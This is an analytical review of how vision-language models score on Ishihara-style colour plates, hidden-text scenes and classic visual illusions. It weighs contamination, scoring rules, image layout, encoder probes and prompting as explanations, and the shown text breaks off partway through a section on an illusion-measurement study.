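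Reasoning step by step before answering raised GPT-4o's score to 66.8% and Gemini's to 60.0%. This surprised Liang and colleagues, since people read plates at a glance. They found that the models first had to infer that the dots might form a digit. OpenAI's o3, which is trained to reason before answering, scored 63.1%. Liang and colleagues suggest that o3 may have overthought the task, but it got about six fewer plates right than GPT-4o, a gap that could easily be due to chance. As in Ling's study, model size made little difference on the plates. The rank correlation between size and score was 0.25, which was not statistically significant, compared with 0.76 for the perception and reasoning tasks as a whole.

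The team also converted all the images to greyscale. On the plates, about half of the models improved and half got worse. Liang and colleagues conclude that colour may not have been very important to the task. A simpler explanation is that most models were guessing, in which case their scores would change by chance, rising for about half of them and falling for the other half.

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2025) made the largest of these plate sets with GPT-4o scores for *Assessing Color Vision Test in Large Vision-language Models*. They drew 5,450 new plates so that no model could have seen them in training. About half hide numbers, and the rest hide animals, shapes, letters, Chinese characters or objects. GPT-4o read 23.8% of the numbers, the best result of ten models, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B read 1.6%.

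### Why one model gets four different scores

GPT-4o scored 90.5% on Ishihara's plates, 58.6% in *ColorBench*, 30.8% in *ColorBlindnessEval* and 23.8% on Ye's numbers. The teams may not all have used the same release of the model, since OpenAI updated it several times under one name, but the plates and the way researchers used them differ more obviously.

Scoring explains part of the gap. If every *ColorBench* question had four options, a model that could read 45% of the plates and guessed on the rest would score about 58.6%, and 45% is closer to the 30.8%. Liang and colleagues also used GPT-4o's predictions, along with human judgement, to decide which items to discard, which could have raised or lowered its score. Marking was not the problem in Ye's study, where GPT-4 marked the answers and human markers arrived at almost the same percentage (23.84% for the numbers, against 23.81%).

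Researchers have tested prompts more thoroughly. Ye and colleagues asked about the same plates with and without a hint such as "animals" or "numbers", and over all the categories GPT-4o scored 20.3% with the hint and 18.4% without. In *ColorBench*, step-by-step reasoning raised its score by about eight points. Hayashi found a larger effect when asking GPT-4o to answer as someone with tritanopia would. People with tritanopia see the same numbers on Ishihara's plates as everyone else, so this instruction should change nothing. It lowered GPT-4o's score from 90.5% to 71.4%, and adding an example plate lowered it further, to 42.9%. Prompts can clearly lower a model's score a lot on a small set of plates. But the prompts with which GPT-4o scored 30.8% and 90.5% both asked only for the number, so it seems unlikely that wording produced most of that 60-point gap.

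Contamination would help a model only with Ishihara's own plates, whose answers it might have memorised. GPT-4o answered 74 for the plate showing 97 and for the four plates with no number, which fits this suspicion because 74 is the answer to one of Ishihara's plates. Ye and colleagues also found stock answers on newly drawn plates. They classed 12% of the errors this way and gave 74 as an example. A dotted disc alone seems to be enough to prompt the answer 74.

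On the other hand, a model that had memorised Ishihara's whole answer key could report that normal viewers see nothing on those four plates, though the instruction to give only the answer may have made it less likely to do so. Hayashi and colleagues accept that their models may have seen the plates in training, but argue that this would mainly affect the normal condition and couldn't explain the failures at simulated deficiency. That is a fair defence of their own conclusion, but the normal condition is the relevant one for robustness.

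Their one experiment on memorisation addresses a different concern, that a model might exploit regularities in dot patterns. They trained Qwen2-VL on 10,000 images from *HueManity* (2025), a collection of 83,850 dot images that each hide two characters. The trained model scored 71.4% on Ishihara's plates, which the team compares with 28.6% for Qwen2.5-VL, a different model. MedVLM-R1, which also started from Qwen2-VL but was trained on medical images, scored 57.1%. Without a score for Qwen2-VL before training, nobody can tell how much the dot images helped.

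The layout of the dots might matter as much as contamination. Ishihara designed his plates by hand, while Ling's program scatters circles at random and colours those that land on a digit. If the strokes are thin compared with the dots, the digit's outline is ragged. *HueManity* used large, bold characters to avoid this, and checked its 25 colour pairs with a colour-difference formula and by eye. People's scores of 89% and 94% show that most of the generated plates they saw were legible, so poor drawing can't be the whole explanation. But a plate that is slightly harder for people may be much harder for a model. Apart from Ling's change of font, none of these studies changed the layout while keeping the numbers, colours and prompt the same.

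Researchers have run some direct tests of prompts and scoring, but almost none of contamination and layout, the two explanations that could account for most of the gap. Every comparison between Ishihara's plates and generated ones changes both factors at once. A researcher could separate them by keeping the dots of Ishihara's discs in place and recolouring them to show numbers he never used. Layout would be the better explanation if GPT-4o read the new numbers nearly as well as the old ones, and contamination would be if its score fell to around 30%.

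### Models of 2026

The newest model with a plate score in these studies is an April 2025 version of o3. Searches of preprint and medical databases up to October 2026 found no plate results for models released in 2026, though some may exist. Developers have since replaced all the models whose failures are widely quoted.

Related tests suggest that current models discriminate colours well. When not assigned a colour deficiency, all three of Chen's models ordered the D-15 caps as people with normal colour vision do. *Benchmarking color judgment in multimodal LLMs with CIE-computable ground truth* (2026) reports 91.7% accuracy for GPT-5.4 at ordering colour differences by size, and 87.5% each for Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Neither test hides a figure among dots, so a model could do well on both and still fail to read a plate. *HumanSightBench* (2026) reports scores of 65.4% for GPT-6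 Astra and 37.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol on a broad category of colour-perception questions, but no separate score for plates.

A high score from a new model might also reflect training on similar plates. Ye and colleagues took LLaVA-1.5-7B, which read 15.7% of their plates, and trained it on 70% of the set, after which it read 94.4% of the remaining plates. Its input of 336 by 336 pixels is evidently detailed enough for plates of this kind. But the same program generated the training and test plates, so the gain may not extend to other layouts, let alone to other kinds of clutter. A developer could probably get a similar gain by adding a few thousand dot plates to the training data, even if the model's vision didn't improve in any other way.

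## When a model fails a plate, what has failed?

When a patient reads the 12 but misses the 8, the examiner suspects a problem with the patient's cones. The equivalent conclusion for a VLM is that the model is colour-blind. That claim is testable because the model receives each plate as a file of numbers, and the numbers for *ColorBlindnessEval* are public.

### The answer is in the pixels

Ling and colleagues list the colours of their five sets as red, green and blue values from 0 to 255. In set 1, figure dots are (245, 97, 60) or (242, 85, 45), and background dots are (106, 124, 115). Red minus green is 148 or 157 for the figure and −18 for the background. The table gives this difference for all five sets, along with the average lightness of the listed colours (0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue, a standard formula for screens).

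| Set | Figure, red − green | Background, red − green | Figure, mean lightness | Background, mean lightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148 to 157 | −18 | 132 | 118 |
| 2 | 62 to 147 | 3 to 22 | 162 | 117 |
| 3 | −15 to 23 | 73 to 164 | 146 | 147 |
| 4 | 84 to 133 | −21 to 27 | 147 | 164 |
| 5 | 53 to 193 | 6 to 18 | 136 | 85 |

Subtracting green from red gives at least 53 for every reddish colour and at most 27 for every other colour. A program that compared the result with 40 would separate figure from background in all five sets. The sides are swapped in set 3, where the figure is greenish and the background reddish. Deleting the background dots would then leave the clean control. GPT-4o read 96.2% of the clean controls and 30.8% of the plates, so this simple program would close most of the gap.

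This shows that the file contains the information, but it doesn't make the plates easy. Whoever sets the threshold at 40 already knows which colours matter, while a viewer has to discover that.

The table also shows a flaw in the plates. In set 1, the figure's two colours have lightness values of 127 and 137 and the background has 118, so a program that ignored hue could still separate the figure from the background. Set 1 is therefore not strictly pseudo-isochromatic. A person with total colour blindness, who should see no digit on a well-made plate, might see one here. In each of the other four sets, the figure and background overlap in lightness, though in sets 2 and 5 the figure is much lighter on average.

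The models tended to do worst on set 3, which is the best balanced, so they may depend on lightness more than hue. This is only weak evidence, because set 1 has three colours and set 3 has ten, and the models did not do best on set 5, which has the largest average difference in lightness.

### Colour vision without the dots

The cap-ordering test in *Telling Is Not Seeing* measures colour vision more directly than plates do, because the caps are plain patches of colour with no hidden figure. The normal order follows the colour circle. People with a colour-vision deficiency place certain hues from opposite sides of the circle next to each other, so a line drawn from cap to cap in their order cuts across it. The direction of these crossings shows whether the deficiency is protan, deutan or tritan.

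Chen scored these crossings with a standard clinical method and took the pattern for each deficiency from published results for 39 colour-blind people. By that measure, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol had normal colour vision on the original images. When Chen recoloured the images to imitate a deficiency, at least 54 of each model's 60 orders matched the pattern for that deficiency.

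The normal result is convincing because the test detected the deficiency nearly every time Chen recoloured the image to remove the relevant colour differences. So these three models are not colour-blind in the sense that the D-15 measures. Chen also tested four open models, including Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which read only 1.6% of Ye's numbers. Three of the four couldn't do the task even without an assigned deficiency, possibly because they had trouble ordering the caps rather than trouble with colour. GPT-4o didn't take the test. Chen's study also included no dot plates, and a model that sees flat colours well could still be unable to assemble a digit from scattered dots.

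### Dots that straddle patches

To read a plate, a model has to treat dots in different patches as parts of one shape, and the patch grid may make this harder. In the LLaVA-1.5 example, a dot about ten pixels wide lands at random on a grid of 14-pixel patches. It fits inside one patch only if its position falls within a four-pixel range in each direction, which has a probability of (4/14)², or about 8%, so the grid splits more than nine dots in ten.

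In *Grid2Matrix*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how such cuts affect what an encoder retains. Their images are square grids of coloured cells, always 512 by 512 pixels, which the encoders divide into 16-pixel patches. They used a *probe*, a small network that learns to predict the grid from the encoder's output while the encoder stays frozen. The probe recovered cells inside a patch more often than cells that touched or crossed a patch boundary. As a result, some grids were easier than slightly coarser ones because their cells lined up better with the patches.

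The effect mattered mainly on very dense grids. With 32 cells to a side, each cell fills one patch exactly, and the probes for both Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B recovered every cell. With 64 cells to a side, four cells share each patch, and the probes got 55% and 69% of cells right, while guessing among the three colours would get 33%. Patch boundaries probably make plates harder to read too, but they can't make plates unreadable. LLaVA-1.5 kept its patch size throughout Ye's training experiment and still read 94.4% of new plates afterwards.

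### Shrinking the picture

A plate has structure at two scales. Each dot has its own size and shade, and together the dots form a digit. A model might detect the dots but miss the digit. *SemVink* (Li, Cai and Wang, 2025) tested this with HC-Bench, a set of 112 generated scenes such as landscapes and city streets. Half hide text, in Latin and other scripts, and half hide an object such as a face or an animal. A person can see the hidden content by zooming out or squinting.

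Li and colleagues asked 11 models what each image contained and whether it hid anything. The models included o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and none is newer than 2025. No model found more than three of the 56 hidden texts or objects (5.36%). Naming the hidden content in a follow-up question raised the best score only to 10.71%. Worked examples and instructions to zoom or adjust the contrast barely helped. When the team shrank the images from between 512 and 1,440 pixels to between 32 and 128 pixels, the models' scores rose to between 91% and 100%.

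Shrinking an image removes much of its information and adds none, so everything the models used to answer correctly was already in the original. They evidently knew the words and objects too, but they couldn't use the coarse pattern while the fine detail was present.

The scores after shrinking may be somewhat too high. Li and colleagues chose the range of sizes by trying several on one image, which hid the words "New York", and they report a range rather than a single size for the full test. If they counted an answer as correct when it was right at any size in the range, each model had several chances. They also tried changing the brightness and contrast, but only on that same image. This failed for all five models they tested, and a further treatment with edge detection and colour segmentation worked for only one. A single image isn't enough to show that these methods fail in general.

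Why shrinking works is less certain. Li and colleagues point to repetition, since the large images produced about 1,000 nearly identical lists of numbers and the small ones about ten. But most models cut a smaller image into fewer patches, so the number of repeats would fall even if their proportion stayed the same. In its standard form, LLaVA-1.5 resizes every image to 336 by 336 pixels, so it would enlarge the shrunken images again and cut them into the usual 576 patches. Its score still rose from 0 to 91% on text and 98% on objects, which suggests that losing the fine detail mattered more than having fewer patches.

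Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, also hid words in scenes and found that accuracy rose as they shrank the images. But performance fell when they enlarged the shrunken images again. They conclude that the models depended on local texture rather than true geometry. LLaVA's result on HC-Bench suggests the opposite, but the two teams used different images, so the question remains open.

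Neither team shrank dot plates, though shrinking would be expected to help because it averages neighbouring dots, which cancels random differences in lightness and keeps consistent differences in hue. In Ling's third set, the red value minus the green value averages about 5 for the figure's colours and 129 for the background's, while their average lightness is almost the same. A shrunken plate would show a dull green digit on a red disc, with both colours somewhat paler because of the white gaps between dots. Anyone with access to the published plates could shrink them and test whether models can read the result.

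### Which part has to change?

Gao and colleagues also built the Turing Eye Test, which has 150 dot plates, 150 scenes with hidden text, 150 distorted three-dimensional characters and 40 fused Chinese characters. They tested 15 models, the newest from mid-2025, and had each model answer every item 32 times. All 15 models scored zero on the dot plates on the single-attempt measure. When a plate counted as solved if any of the 32 answers was right, OpenAI's o1 solved two plates and the other models solved none.

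A score of zero out of 150 rules out a true accuracy above about 2.4%, so bad luck can't explain it. But these plates must be harder than Ling's, since GPT-4o read 30.8% of those. Gao's program adds dots whose colours partly resemble the figure's. The results table has no human scores or clean controls, so the zeros alone don't show whether people could read the plates.

Training experiments provide some of the missing evidence. The team took Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which scored zero, and trained different parts of it on the tasks while keeping the rest frozen. The table gives the percentage of items solved on a single attempt.

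| Part trained | Dot plates | Hidden text | 3D characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Language model only | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Projection only | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Vision encoder only | 87.3 | 86.7 | 94.0 |
| Encoder and projection | 99.3 | 82.0 | 95.3 |
| Everything | 77.3 | 90.0 | 95.3 |

The plates evidently contain readable figures, because a trained model can read nearly all of them. The contrast between 87.3% and 0.7% also suggests that the encoder is the weak point. Training doesn't always produce this contrast, since on three older benchmarks of text reading, geometry and simple scenes, the training curves looked similar whichever part the team trained.

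Gao and colleagues conclude that visual detail disappears before the language model can reason about it. They support this with a bound:

prediction error ≤ L × (encoding gap + projection gap)

The encoding gap is the difference between the encoder's output and an ideal description of the image for the task. The projection gap is what the conversion for the language model loses, and L is a constant that depends on the task. The formula gives an upper limit on the error, so it can't show that there must be any error. To show that, the paper argues that images with the same meaning but different geometry end up much closer together after the projection. If plates showing 20 and 29 became exactly the same list of numbers, no amount of reasoning could tell them apart. But they could move closer together without becoming identical, just as towns on a map stay separate when the map is shrunk to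 a hundredth of its scale. Experiments would have to show whether two plates become indistinguishable.

The training results don't show which part failed either. If training the language model doesn't help, the frozen encoder may have discarded the digit, or it may have kept the information in a form the language model couldn't learn to use from the examples it had. Retraining the language model raised the share of plates solved with 32 attempts from 1.3% to 14.0%. Some of that gain could come from better guessing, since training teaches a model which kinds of answer are likely, but the encoder could also be passing on a little information about the digit.

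Encoder training also helped less than it appears to from the percentages. Gao and colleagues report that the gains didn't carry over to tasks with a different visual style, and they suspect the encoder had memorised patterns specific to each task. This makes it more doubtful that the gains of Ye's trained LLaVA would extend to other plates.

### What the encoder keeps

The main experiment in *Grid2Matrix* points to a failure in a different part of the model. The model sees a grid of coloured cells with a key, such as white = 0, red = 1 and blue = 2, and has to write out the numbers in order. InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B made no mistakes on 2 by 2 grids, but neither completed a single 9 by 9 grid correctly. The probes still recovered every cell at 32 by 32, so the encoders had kept the colours and their positions, but the full models couldn't report them. *Grid2Matrix* calls this *digital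 agnosia*, after the neurological condition in which people can't recognise what they see even though their eyes work.

Larger and newer models do not all have the same limit. With three colours, Gemini 3 Flash completed 97.3% of the 9 by 9 grids without a mistake and 69.7% of the 12 by 12 ones. GPT-5-mini completed 97.3% of the 6 by 6 grids and none of the 9 by 9 ones.

The comparison between probe and model is not entirely fair, because the probe was trained on grids while the models had to do the task without training. Writing out a grid also requires a model to keep its place through dozens or hundreds of numbers. The open models made more errors towards the right and further down, as one would expect if they were losing their place. Part of the collapse therefore comes from difficulty writing out the grid rather than seeing it. That difficulty can't explain failures on plates, which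 require an answer of only one or two characters.

The probe also doesn't show that the encoder had assembled a shape. A list of the correct colour at every position contains all the information needed to find a digit, as the pixels do, but something still has to group the matching colours. The encoder may preserve local colours, as *Grid2Matrix* found, but leave the digit too scattered for the language model to recover, as the Turing Eye Test suggests. Both results would then be correct, and the failure would be in grouping. However, the two teams used different Qwen models and different images, and neither trained a probe to read the digit on a plate. That experiment would be straightforward. If a probe on a frozen encoder could name the hidden number while the full model couldn't, the fault would lie after the encoder.

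*Grid2Matrix* counts against one part of Gao and colleagues' explanation. They suspect that encoders lose spatial detail because their training matches images to text, but later training as part of a full VLM, which also involves text, improved the encoders. On 32 by 32 grids, a probe recovered 75.4% of cells from the original encoder and 100% from the version inside Qwen3-VL-8B. *Grid2Matrix* suggests that documents, charts and tables in the later training helped, along with a better way of encoding position. Some of the original encoder's weak spots remained in the same places on the image. Making the encoder bigger did not reliably help. InternVL's probe scores improved with a much larger encoder, but the full 38-billion-parameter model did worse on 12 by 12 grids than the 14-billion one.

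Broader evidence suggests that VLMs leave visual information unused. Fu and colleagues (2025), cited in *Grid2Matrix*, found that VLMs often fail to use depth information that their own encoders contain. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Genpei Zhang (2026) tested six open models, from LLaVA-1.5 to Qwen3-VL-8B, by blurring the part of an image that a question asked about and checking whether the answer changed. On 83 selected items, probes could tell blurred from clean images with 72–79% accuracy, but the models' most likely next word changed on only 2–11% of the same items.

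These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Zhang selected the 83 items because blurring hardly affected Qwen3-VL's output, so that model's low rate follows from the selection (the other five models' rates don't follow so directly). A probe can also detect blur without detecting the information the question asks for, and an answer should stay the same if the blurred region is still recognisable. The result shows that encoders register changes that don't affect the answer, but not that this happens on plates.

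### Testing one step at a time

Researchers could locate the failure more precisely by testing the same model on each step separately. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues did this in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) for factual questions about photographs, such as where an insect comes from. When a model answered wrongly, they checked whether it could recognise the insect and, if it could, asked again with the insect named in the question. A model that then answered correctly had the fact stored but had failed to retrieve it when the question didn't name the insect.

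For plates, the steps would be to name the colour of a single dot, say whether two distant dots have similar colours, read the clean control, and read the whole plate at full size and after shrinking. A model that passed everything except the full-size plate would have a problem with grouping or scale rather than colour. Vo and colleagues warn that labels of this kind describe how a model behaved on particular checks and don't establish the cause. Here, for example, shrinking changes dot size, lightness and the number of patches together, so an improvement after shrinking can't show which change caused it.

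### When the model can edit the image

The models discussed so far had to answer from the image as given. Some models, such as OpenAI's o3, can also use software tools while they reason, for instance to crop an image or run code. A model with these tools could subtract the green channel from the red, apply a threshold and look at the result. It might then read Ling's plates almost perfectly without any change to its encoder or language model.

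Gao and colleagues don't count this as seeing. They think the reasoning still happens in text, and the tools only give new pictures to a system with the same weakness. Li and colleagues take a more practical view and recommend that developers build in operations such as shrinking an image, because it takes little compute, needs no retraining and works with every model they tried.

Which view is right depends on what the score is for. To test whether the encoder and language model can separate a figure from its background, a researcher has to switch the tools off. Otherwise the program does the separating, and the score reflects the model's ability to choose the right program. For someone who only needs the right answer, it doesn't matter which part of the system produces it, and robustness as defined at the outset also concerns the answer. Even without tools, no model receives an image completely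 unaltered. LLaVA-1.5 resizes every picture before its encoder receives it, and the size has a large effect on whether hidden content is visible. A score without tools therefore applies to a particular resolution, much as a patient's result applies to a plate held 75 centimetres away.

The prompt also makes scores harder to interpret. Ling's prompt identifies the image as an Ishihara plate, which for a model with tools is almost an instruction to separate the colours. A photograph of a cluttered shelf comes with no such hint. If a model with tools reads plates only when told what they are, its score is weak evidence of whether it would notice that an ordinary photograph needed the same treatment. Researchers could test this by giving a model with tools the plates and a neutral question such as "What is in this image?"

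They would also need a record of which tools the model actually used. In one of Gao's examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro received a castle scene with a hidden word and answered "castle". Its written reasoning included a statement that it had scanned the image "and its cropped versions" for text. That statement is not evidence that the model cropped the image, or that it processed any crops it made.

Finally, tools create more opportunities for false readings. A model that tries ten sizes and several colour filters may produce a pattern that resembles a digit, even on a plate that contains none. Researchers who allow tools should therefore include plates with no hidden figure and count how often the model reports a number on them. GPT-4o's stock answer of 74 shows that false readings also occur without tools.

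## Do models see illusions, or do they recognise famous pictures?

Stock answers, such as the 74 that some models gave for many plates, are a greater risk with illusions. The best-known illusions are all over the internet, usually next to an explanation of what people see and what the measured lengths are, so a model could give either answer without comparing the lines. Researchers also disagree about which answer should count as correct.

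### One reply, opposite marks

*IllusionVQA* (Shahgir, Sayeed and colleagues, 2024) uses multiple-choice questions about illusions and, where possible, includes the most likely human misperception among the wrong options. For example, it would mark a model wrong for answering that the line with the outward fins is longer in a Müller-Lyer figure with two equal lines. *HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) also marks answers against physical fact.

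*Grounding Visual Illusions in Language* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2023), whose test set is called GVIL, would call the same reply "humanlike" as long as the model had called the lines equal in a picture without fins. *Evaluating Model Perception of Color Illusions in Photorealistic Scenes* (Mao, Tang and Suhr, 2024) uses similar scoring for RCID, a large set of colour illusions. It calls the illusory answer human-like when the question asks about human perception, and also calls it deception when the question asks about pixel values.

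The table applies each rule to the two equal lines, although RCID itself contains only colours.

| Whose rule | "The line with outward fins is longer" | "They are the same length" |
|---|---|---|
| Shahgir and colleagues | Wrong | Right |
| Guan and colleagues | Wrong | Right |
| Zhang and colleagues | Human-like | No illusion |
| Mao and colleagues, question about perception | Human-like | No illusion |
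| Mao and colleagues, question about pixel values | Deceived | No illusion |
| Ullman | Human-like | Not human-like |

Ullman also accepts the reply that one line looks longer but the two are equal, which is probably what an educated person would say. A one-word or yes/no format doesn't allow that reply.

People can do badly on illusion questions when their answers are marked against what is physically in the image. Shahgir and colleagues had three people answer the IllusionVQA questions and took the majority vote. On the 23 colour items, the majority vote was right on 14, while GPT-4V, given four worked examples, was right on 19. On the 46 size items, the scores were 29 and 32. The people probably lost many of these marks because they experienced the illusions in the normal way. A model with the same visual biases would lose marks too.

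### Results from older models

Across all 435 questions in IllusionVQA, people scored 91.0% and GPT-4V scored 63.0%. Nearly a third of the questions concerned impossible objects, such as an elephant whose legs turn into background, and people got 98.5% of those right, compared with 59.0% for GPT-4V. Other categories included edited scenes and upside-down pictures. Only a minority of the questions concerned misjudged sizes, angles or colours, so the overall score mostly measures how well a model makes sense of odd pictures.

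Shahgir and colleagues also tried to limit contamination. They collected more than 3,500 images from the internet and left out any that GPT-4V could describe accurately. This removed many pictures that the model might have recognised, but it also biased the test against GPT-4V in particular.

HallusionBench includes 72 questions about original illusions and 72 about edited versions in which the correct answer may differ. GPT-4V could name the famous illusions but often gave the answer for the original when shown the edited version. LLaVA-1.5 did badly on both. Over all topics, which include charts, maps and videos, GPT-4V answered 31.4% of questions correctly for every version of the image, compared with 15.6% for random guessing. (Guan and colleagues use "visual illusion" for any misreading of an image by a model, so their percentage of "visual illusion" errors doesn't measure susceptibility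 to figures like the Müller-Lyer.)

The GVIL experiments tested small models from 2022 and 2023. Many answers were unusable because the model couldn't tell that two objects were identical in the picture without the illusion. Among the rest, larger models tended to give more human-like answers. The evidence for this trend is thin, since each of the eight reported correlations is based on four model sizes and only three of the correlations were significant at the 5% level.

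RCID has 19,000 images, and 241 people helped check which ones deceived viewers, with five people judging each image. An image counted as an illusion if it deceived most of the five, and as a control if it deceived none. The researchers first trained several open models to compare colours in images without illusions, so that failures on the illusions would be easier to interpret. The models then scored above 75% on the controls but did much worse on the illusions. Some errors matched what people see, and others matched neither human perception nor the pixels.

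These models gave almost the same answers whether they were asked about pixel values or human perception. A researcher could therefore score nearly identical answers as human-like or as deceived by the illusion, depending only on the question. The models in all four projects are now outdated.

### Illusions that aren't there

To test whether a model is comparing or only recalling, researchers can alter a famous figure so that the usual answer is false.

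For each of his ten illusions, Ullman made a similar picture in which a person sees nothing deceptive. He drew Müller-Lyer arrows with shafts of obviously different lengths, a grid with real grey blobs where people normally imagine them, and an ordinary duck in place of the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit. He calls these pictures "illusion-illusions". He also made simpler controls for nine of the ten illusions.

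GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro recognised most of the real illusions, but they also described most of the illusion-illusions as illusions. When Ullman added "in the following visual illusion" to the question, they described all or nearly all of the illusion-illusions that way. The other five models gave mixed answers that suggested general weakness more than any particular error.

The phrase is a false hint that might also lead a person to look for a trick. But the three models made the mistake without the hint, and they sometimes made it on the controls, which Ullman had not designed to resemble illusions. He concludes that the models were probably matching pictures to similar ones in their training data. His study used one picture of each kind per illusion and assumed how people would answer, so it shows that the error occurs but not how often it would on a larger set.

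### Original and altered versions

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) measured the error on more images in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*. They used six illusions, including the Müller-Lyer and the Ebbinghaus, in which surrounding circles make two equal circles look different in size. They made 66 pictures of the illusions in their original form and 66 altered so that the correct answer was reversed. They produced each picture at three resolutions, making 396 images in total.

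All five models could name the illusions and give the standard question and answer for each. Their accuracy on the images was as follows.

| Model | Original | Altered | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92.2% | 5.1% | 48.6% |
| o3 | 91.7% | 9.1% | 50.4% |
| o4-mini | 90.4% | 12.1% | 51.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.2% | 26.5% | 49.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.7% | 65.9% | 54.3% |

The questions had yes/no answers, so a wrong answer to an altered image was normally the right answer to the original. GPT-4.1 gave the well-known answer to the original for 92% of the original images and about 95% of the altered ones, where it was false. For o4-mini, the figures were 90% and 88%.

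Claude 3.7 Sonnet seems to be an exception, but it gave the well-known answer to 43% of the originals and 34% of the altered images, a gap of only nine points. Most of its advantage on the altered images therefore comes from answer bias.

Vo and colleagues contrast these results with o4-mini's 71.5% on IllusionVQA, which they suspect came partly from memory. The altered images show that a model can score well on the originals with almost no sensitivity to the lines. But they can't be used to estimate how much of the 71.5% came from memory, because IllusionVQA uses different pictures, offers several answer options and includes many impossible objects.

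Illusions were one of seven tasks in the study. In another, the team added a leg to pictures of animals. The models counted the legs correctly only 2.1% of the time and usually gave the normal number. Yet probes on vision encoders could recover the leg count with 95.3% accuracy, so the models did not lack the information. They may, however, lack information about line lengths.

Another task counts against a purely memory-based explanation. The team drew new grids in which one cell broke the pattern, and asked models how many shapes that cell contained. No model could have memorised these grids, but average accuracy was only 22.4%, and more than half of the wrong answers followed the pattern of the surrounding cells. Context can evidently mislead a model even when the picture isn't famous. Removing the background in all seven tasks raised average accuracy from 17.1% to 38.1%, but most of the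 errors remained.

Vo and colleagues report similar biases in GPT-5 and Grok-4. However, a model that couldn't detect small differences in length would also call every pair of lines equal, so it would get the originals right and the altered images wrong. Researchers need to test models on the altered images with the fins or surrounding circles removed to distinguish poor measurement from memory.

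### Memory or poor measurement?

Sun, Li and colleagues added these controls in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026). They drew 27 kinds of illusion in original and altered versions, with ten strengths of alteration, and then removed the parts that cause the illusion. Each model had to answer both "are they the same?" and "are they different?", and got credit for an image only if both answers were right. A model that guessed would therefore score about 25%. The table shows five of the 15 models.

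| Model | Illusion, original | Illusion, altered | Control, original | Control, altered | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 4.5% | 96.6% | 52.2% | 1.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.5% | 20.9% | 92.1% | 50.2% | 1.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9% | 27.6% | 89.0% | 49.2% | 1.01 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 70.7% | 23.1% | 89.0% | 30.3% | 0.81 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5% | 50.7% | 83.8% | 61.6% | 0.23 |

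The last column is what the paper calls the illusion multiplier:

R = drop from original to altered illusions / drop from original to altered controls

For GPT-5, this is (91.72 − 4.45) / (96.55 − 52.24) = 87.27 / 44.31 ≈ 1.97. About half of GPT-5's drop therefore occurs without any illusion, so part of the problem is that it often misses real differences. The rest depends on the illusion figure, and Sun and colleagues attribute it to memory.

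Adding fins to two lines doesn't change which is longer, so the controls can also test robustness. Adding the fins or other inducing parts lowered GPT-5's accuracy by only about five percentage points when the lines were equal, but by 48 when they differed. GPT-5 mostly kept the right answer when it was the famous one, "equal", but otherwise mostly lost it. This difference is hard to explain by poor measurement alone.

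R must be interpreted carefully because it measures the size of a drop in score and ignores the starting point. Claude Haiku 4.5 has a low R because its scores on original and altered illusions were similar. Qwen2.5-VL-3B has an even lower R, 0.13, because it did badly on both. In the controls, GPT-5's accuracy fell from about 70% to 25% as the alterations became stronger. This is unexplained, since a larger difference in length should be easier to see.

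Telling GPT-5 to ignore prior knowledge and compare the objects carefully raised its accuracy on altered size illusions from 2.0% to 66.0%, about the same as on the controls. But its accuracy on the original illusions fell from 98.4% to 14.1%. With the same instruction, it still got every original control right, so the drop didn't come from a general tendency to answer "different".

Sun and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 can compare the objects once it stops relying on memory. That fits the results for the altered images, but a model that compared the objects accurately would also have recognised that those in the originals were equal. The figures may have distorted its comparison, as they do for people, or it may have recognised each figure and rejected the usual answer because of the instruction not to rely on what it knew. Asking whether two lines are the same can't distinguish these explanations,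 since a model can answer "different" without indicating which line it judged longer.

*Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding* (2026) describes an entry in a contest on this problem. The entry preprocessed each image and used a separate prompt for each of seven types of illusion. Such prompts, like the hint that an image is an Ishihara plate, aren't available for ordinary pictures.

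### Twenty-five figures and eight instructions

In *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) recorded the direction of each answer by asking models which side looked larger. He drew new versions of 25 classical illusions in three conditions. The normal version produces the illusion. The reversed version usually moves the effect to the other side, for example by swapping the fins between the two Müller-Lyer lines. The control version leaves out the parts that cause the illusion. He made four drawings of each illusion in each condition, for a total of 300 images.

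For thirteen of the illusions, the question asked the model to choose between two sides or directions, or to say "same" or its equivalent. For the other twelve, it was a yes/no question, such as whether the lines looked parallel. In these cases the reversed version was another form of the illusion with the same expected answer. Watanabe asked about every image at eight levels of instruction:

| Level | Instruction or question |
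|---|---|
| −1 | States a false fact, that the side opposite the illusion is larger, then asks which looks larger |
| 0 | Asks which looks larger |
| 1 | Warns the model not to let appearances fool it |
| 2 | Asks which is actually larger |
| 3 | Tells the model that the picture is an illusion |
| 4 | Names the kind of illusion, such as one of length |
| 5 | Names the illusion itself |
| 6 | States that the two are equal, then asks which looks larger |

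Only level 2 asks about the physical fact. All the other levels ask how the picture looks.

The models were Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, each tested with thinking off and on. Watanabe wrote three wordings for every level and asked each question 16 times in separate conversations. This gave 300 × 8 × 3 × 16 = 115,200 answers for each of the four combinations of model and thinking setting, or 460,800 in all. The repetitions make the answer rates for these images precise, but the results for each illusion come from only twelve drawings.

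### D and Δ

A simple count of illusory answers could be misleading, because a model might tend to choose the top line, or might recognise a figure and give the answer people usually give. Watanabe uses one measure for each problem.

For the two-sided questions, he ignores answers of "same" and calculates

D = answers naming the illusion side / all answers naming a side

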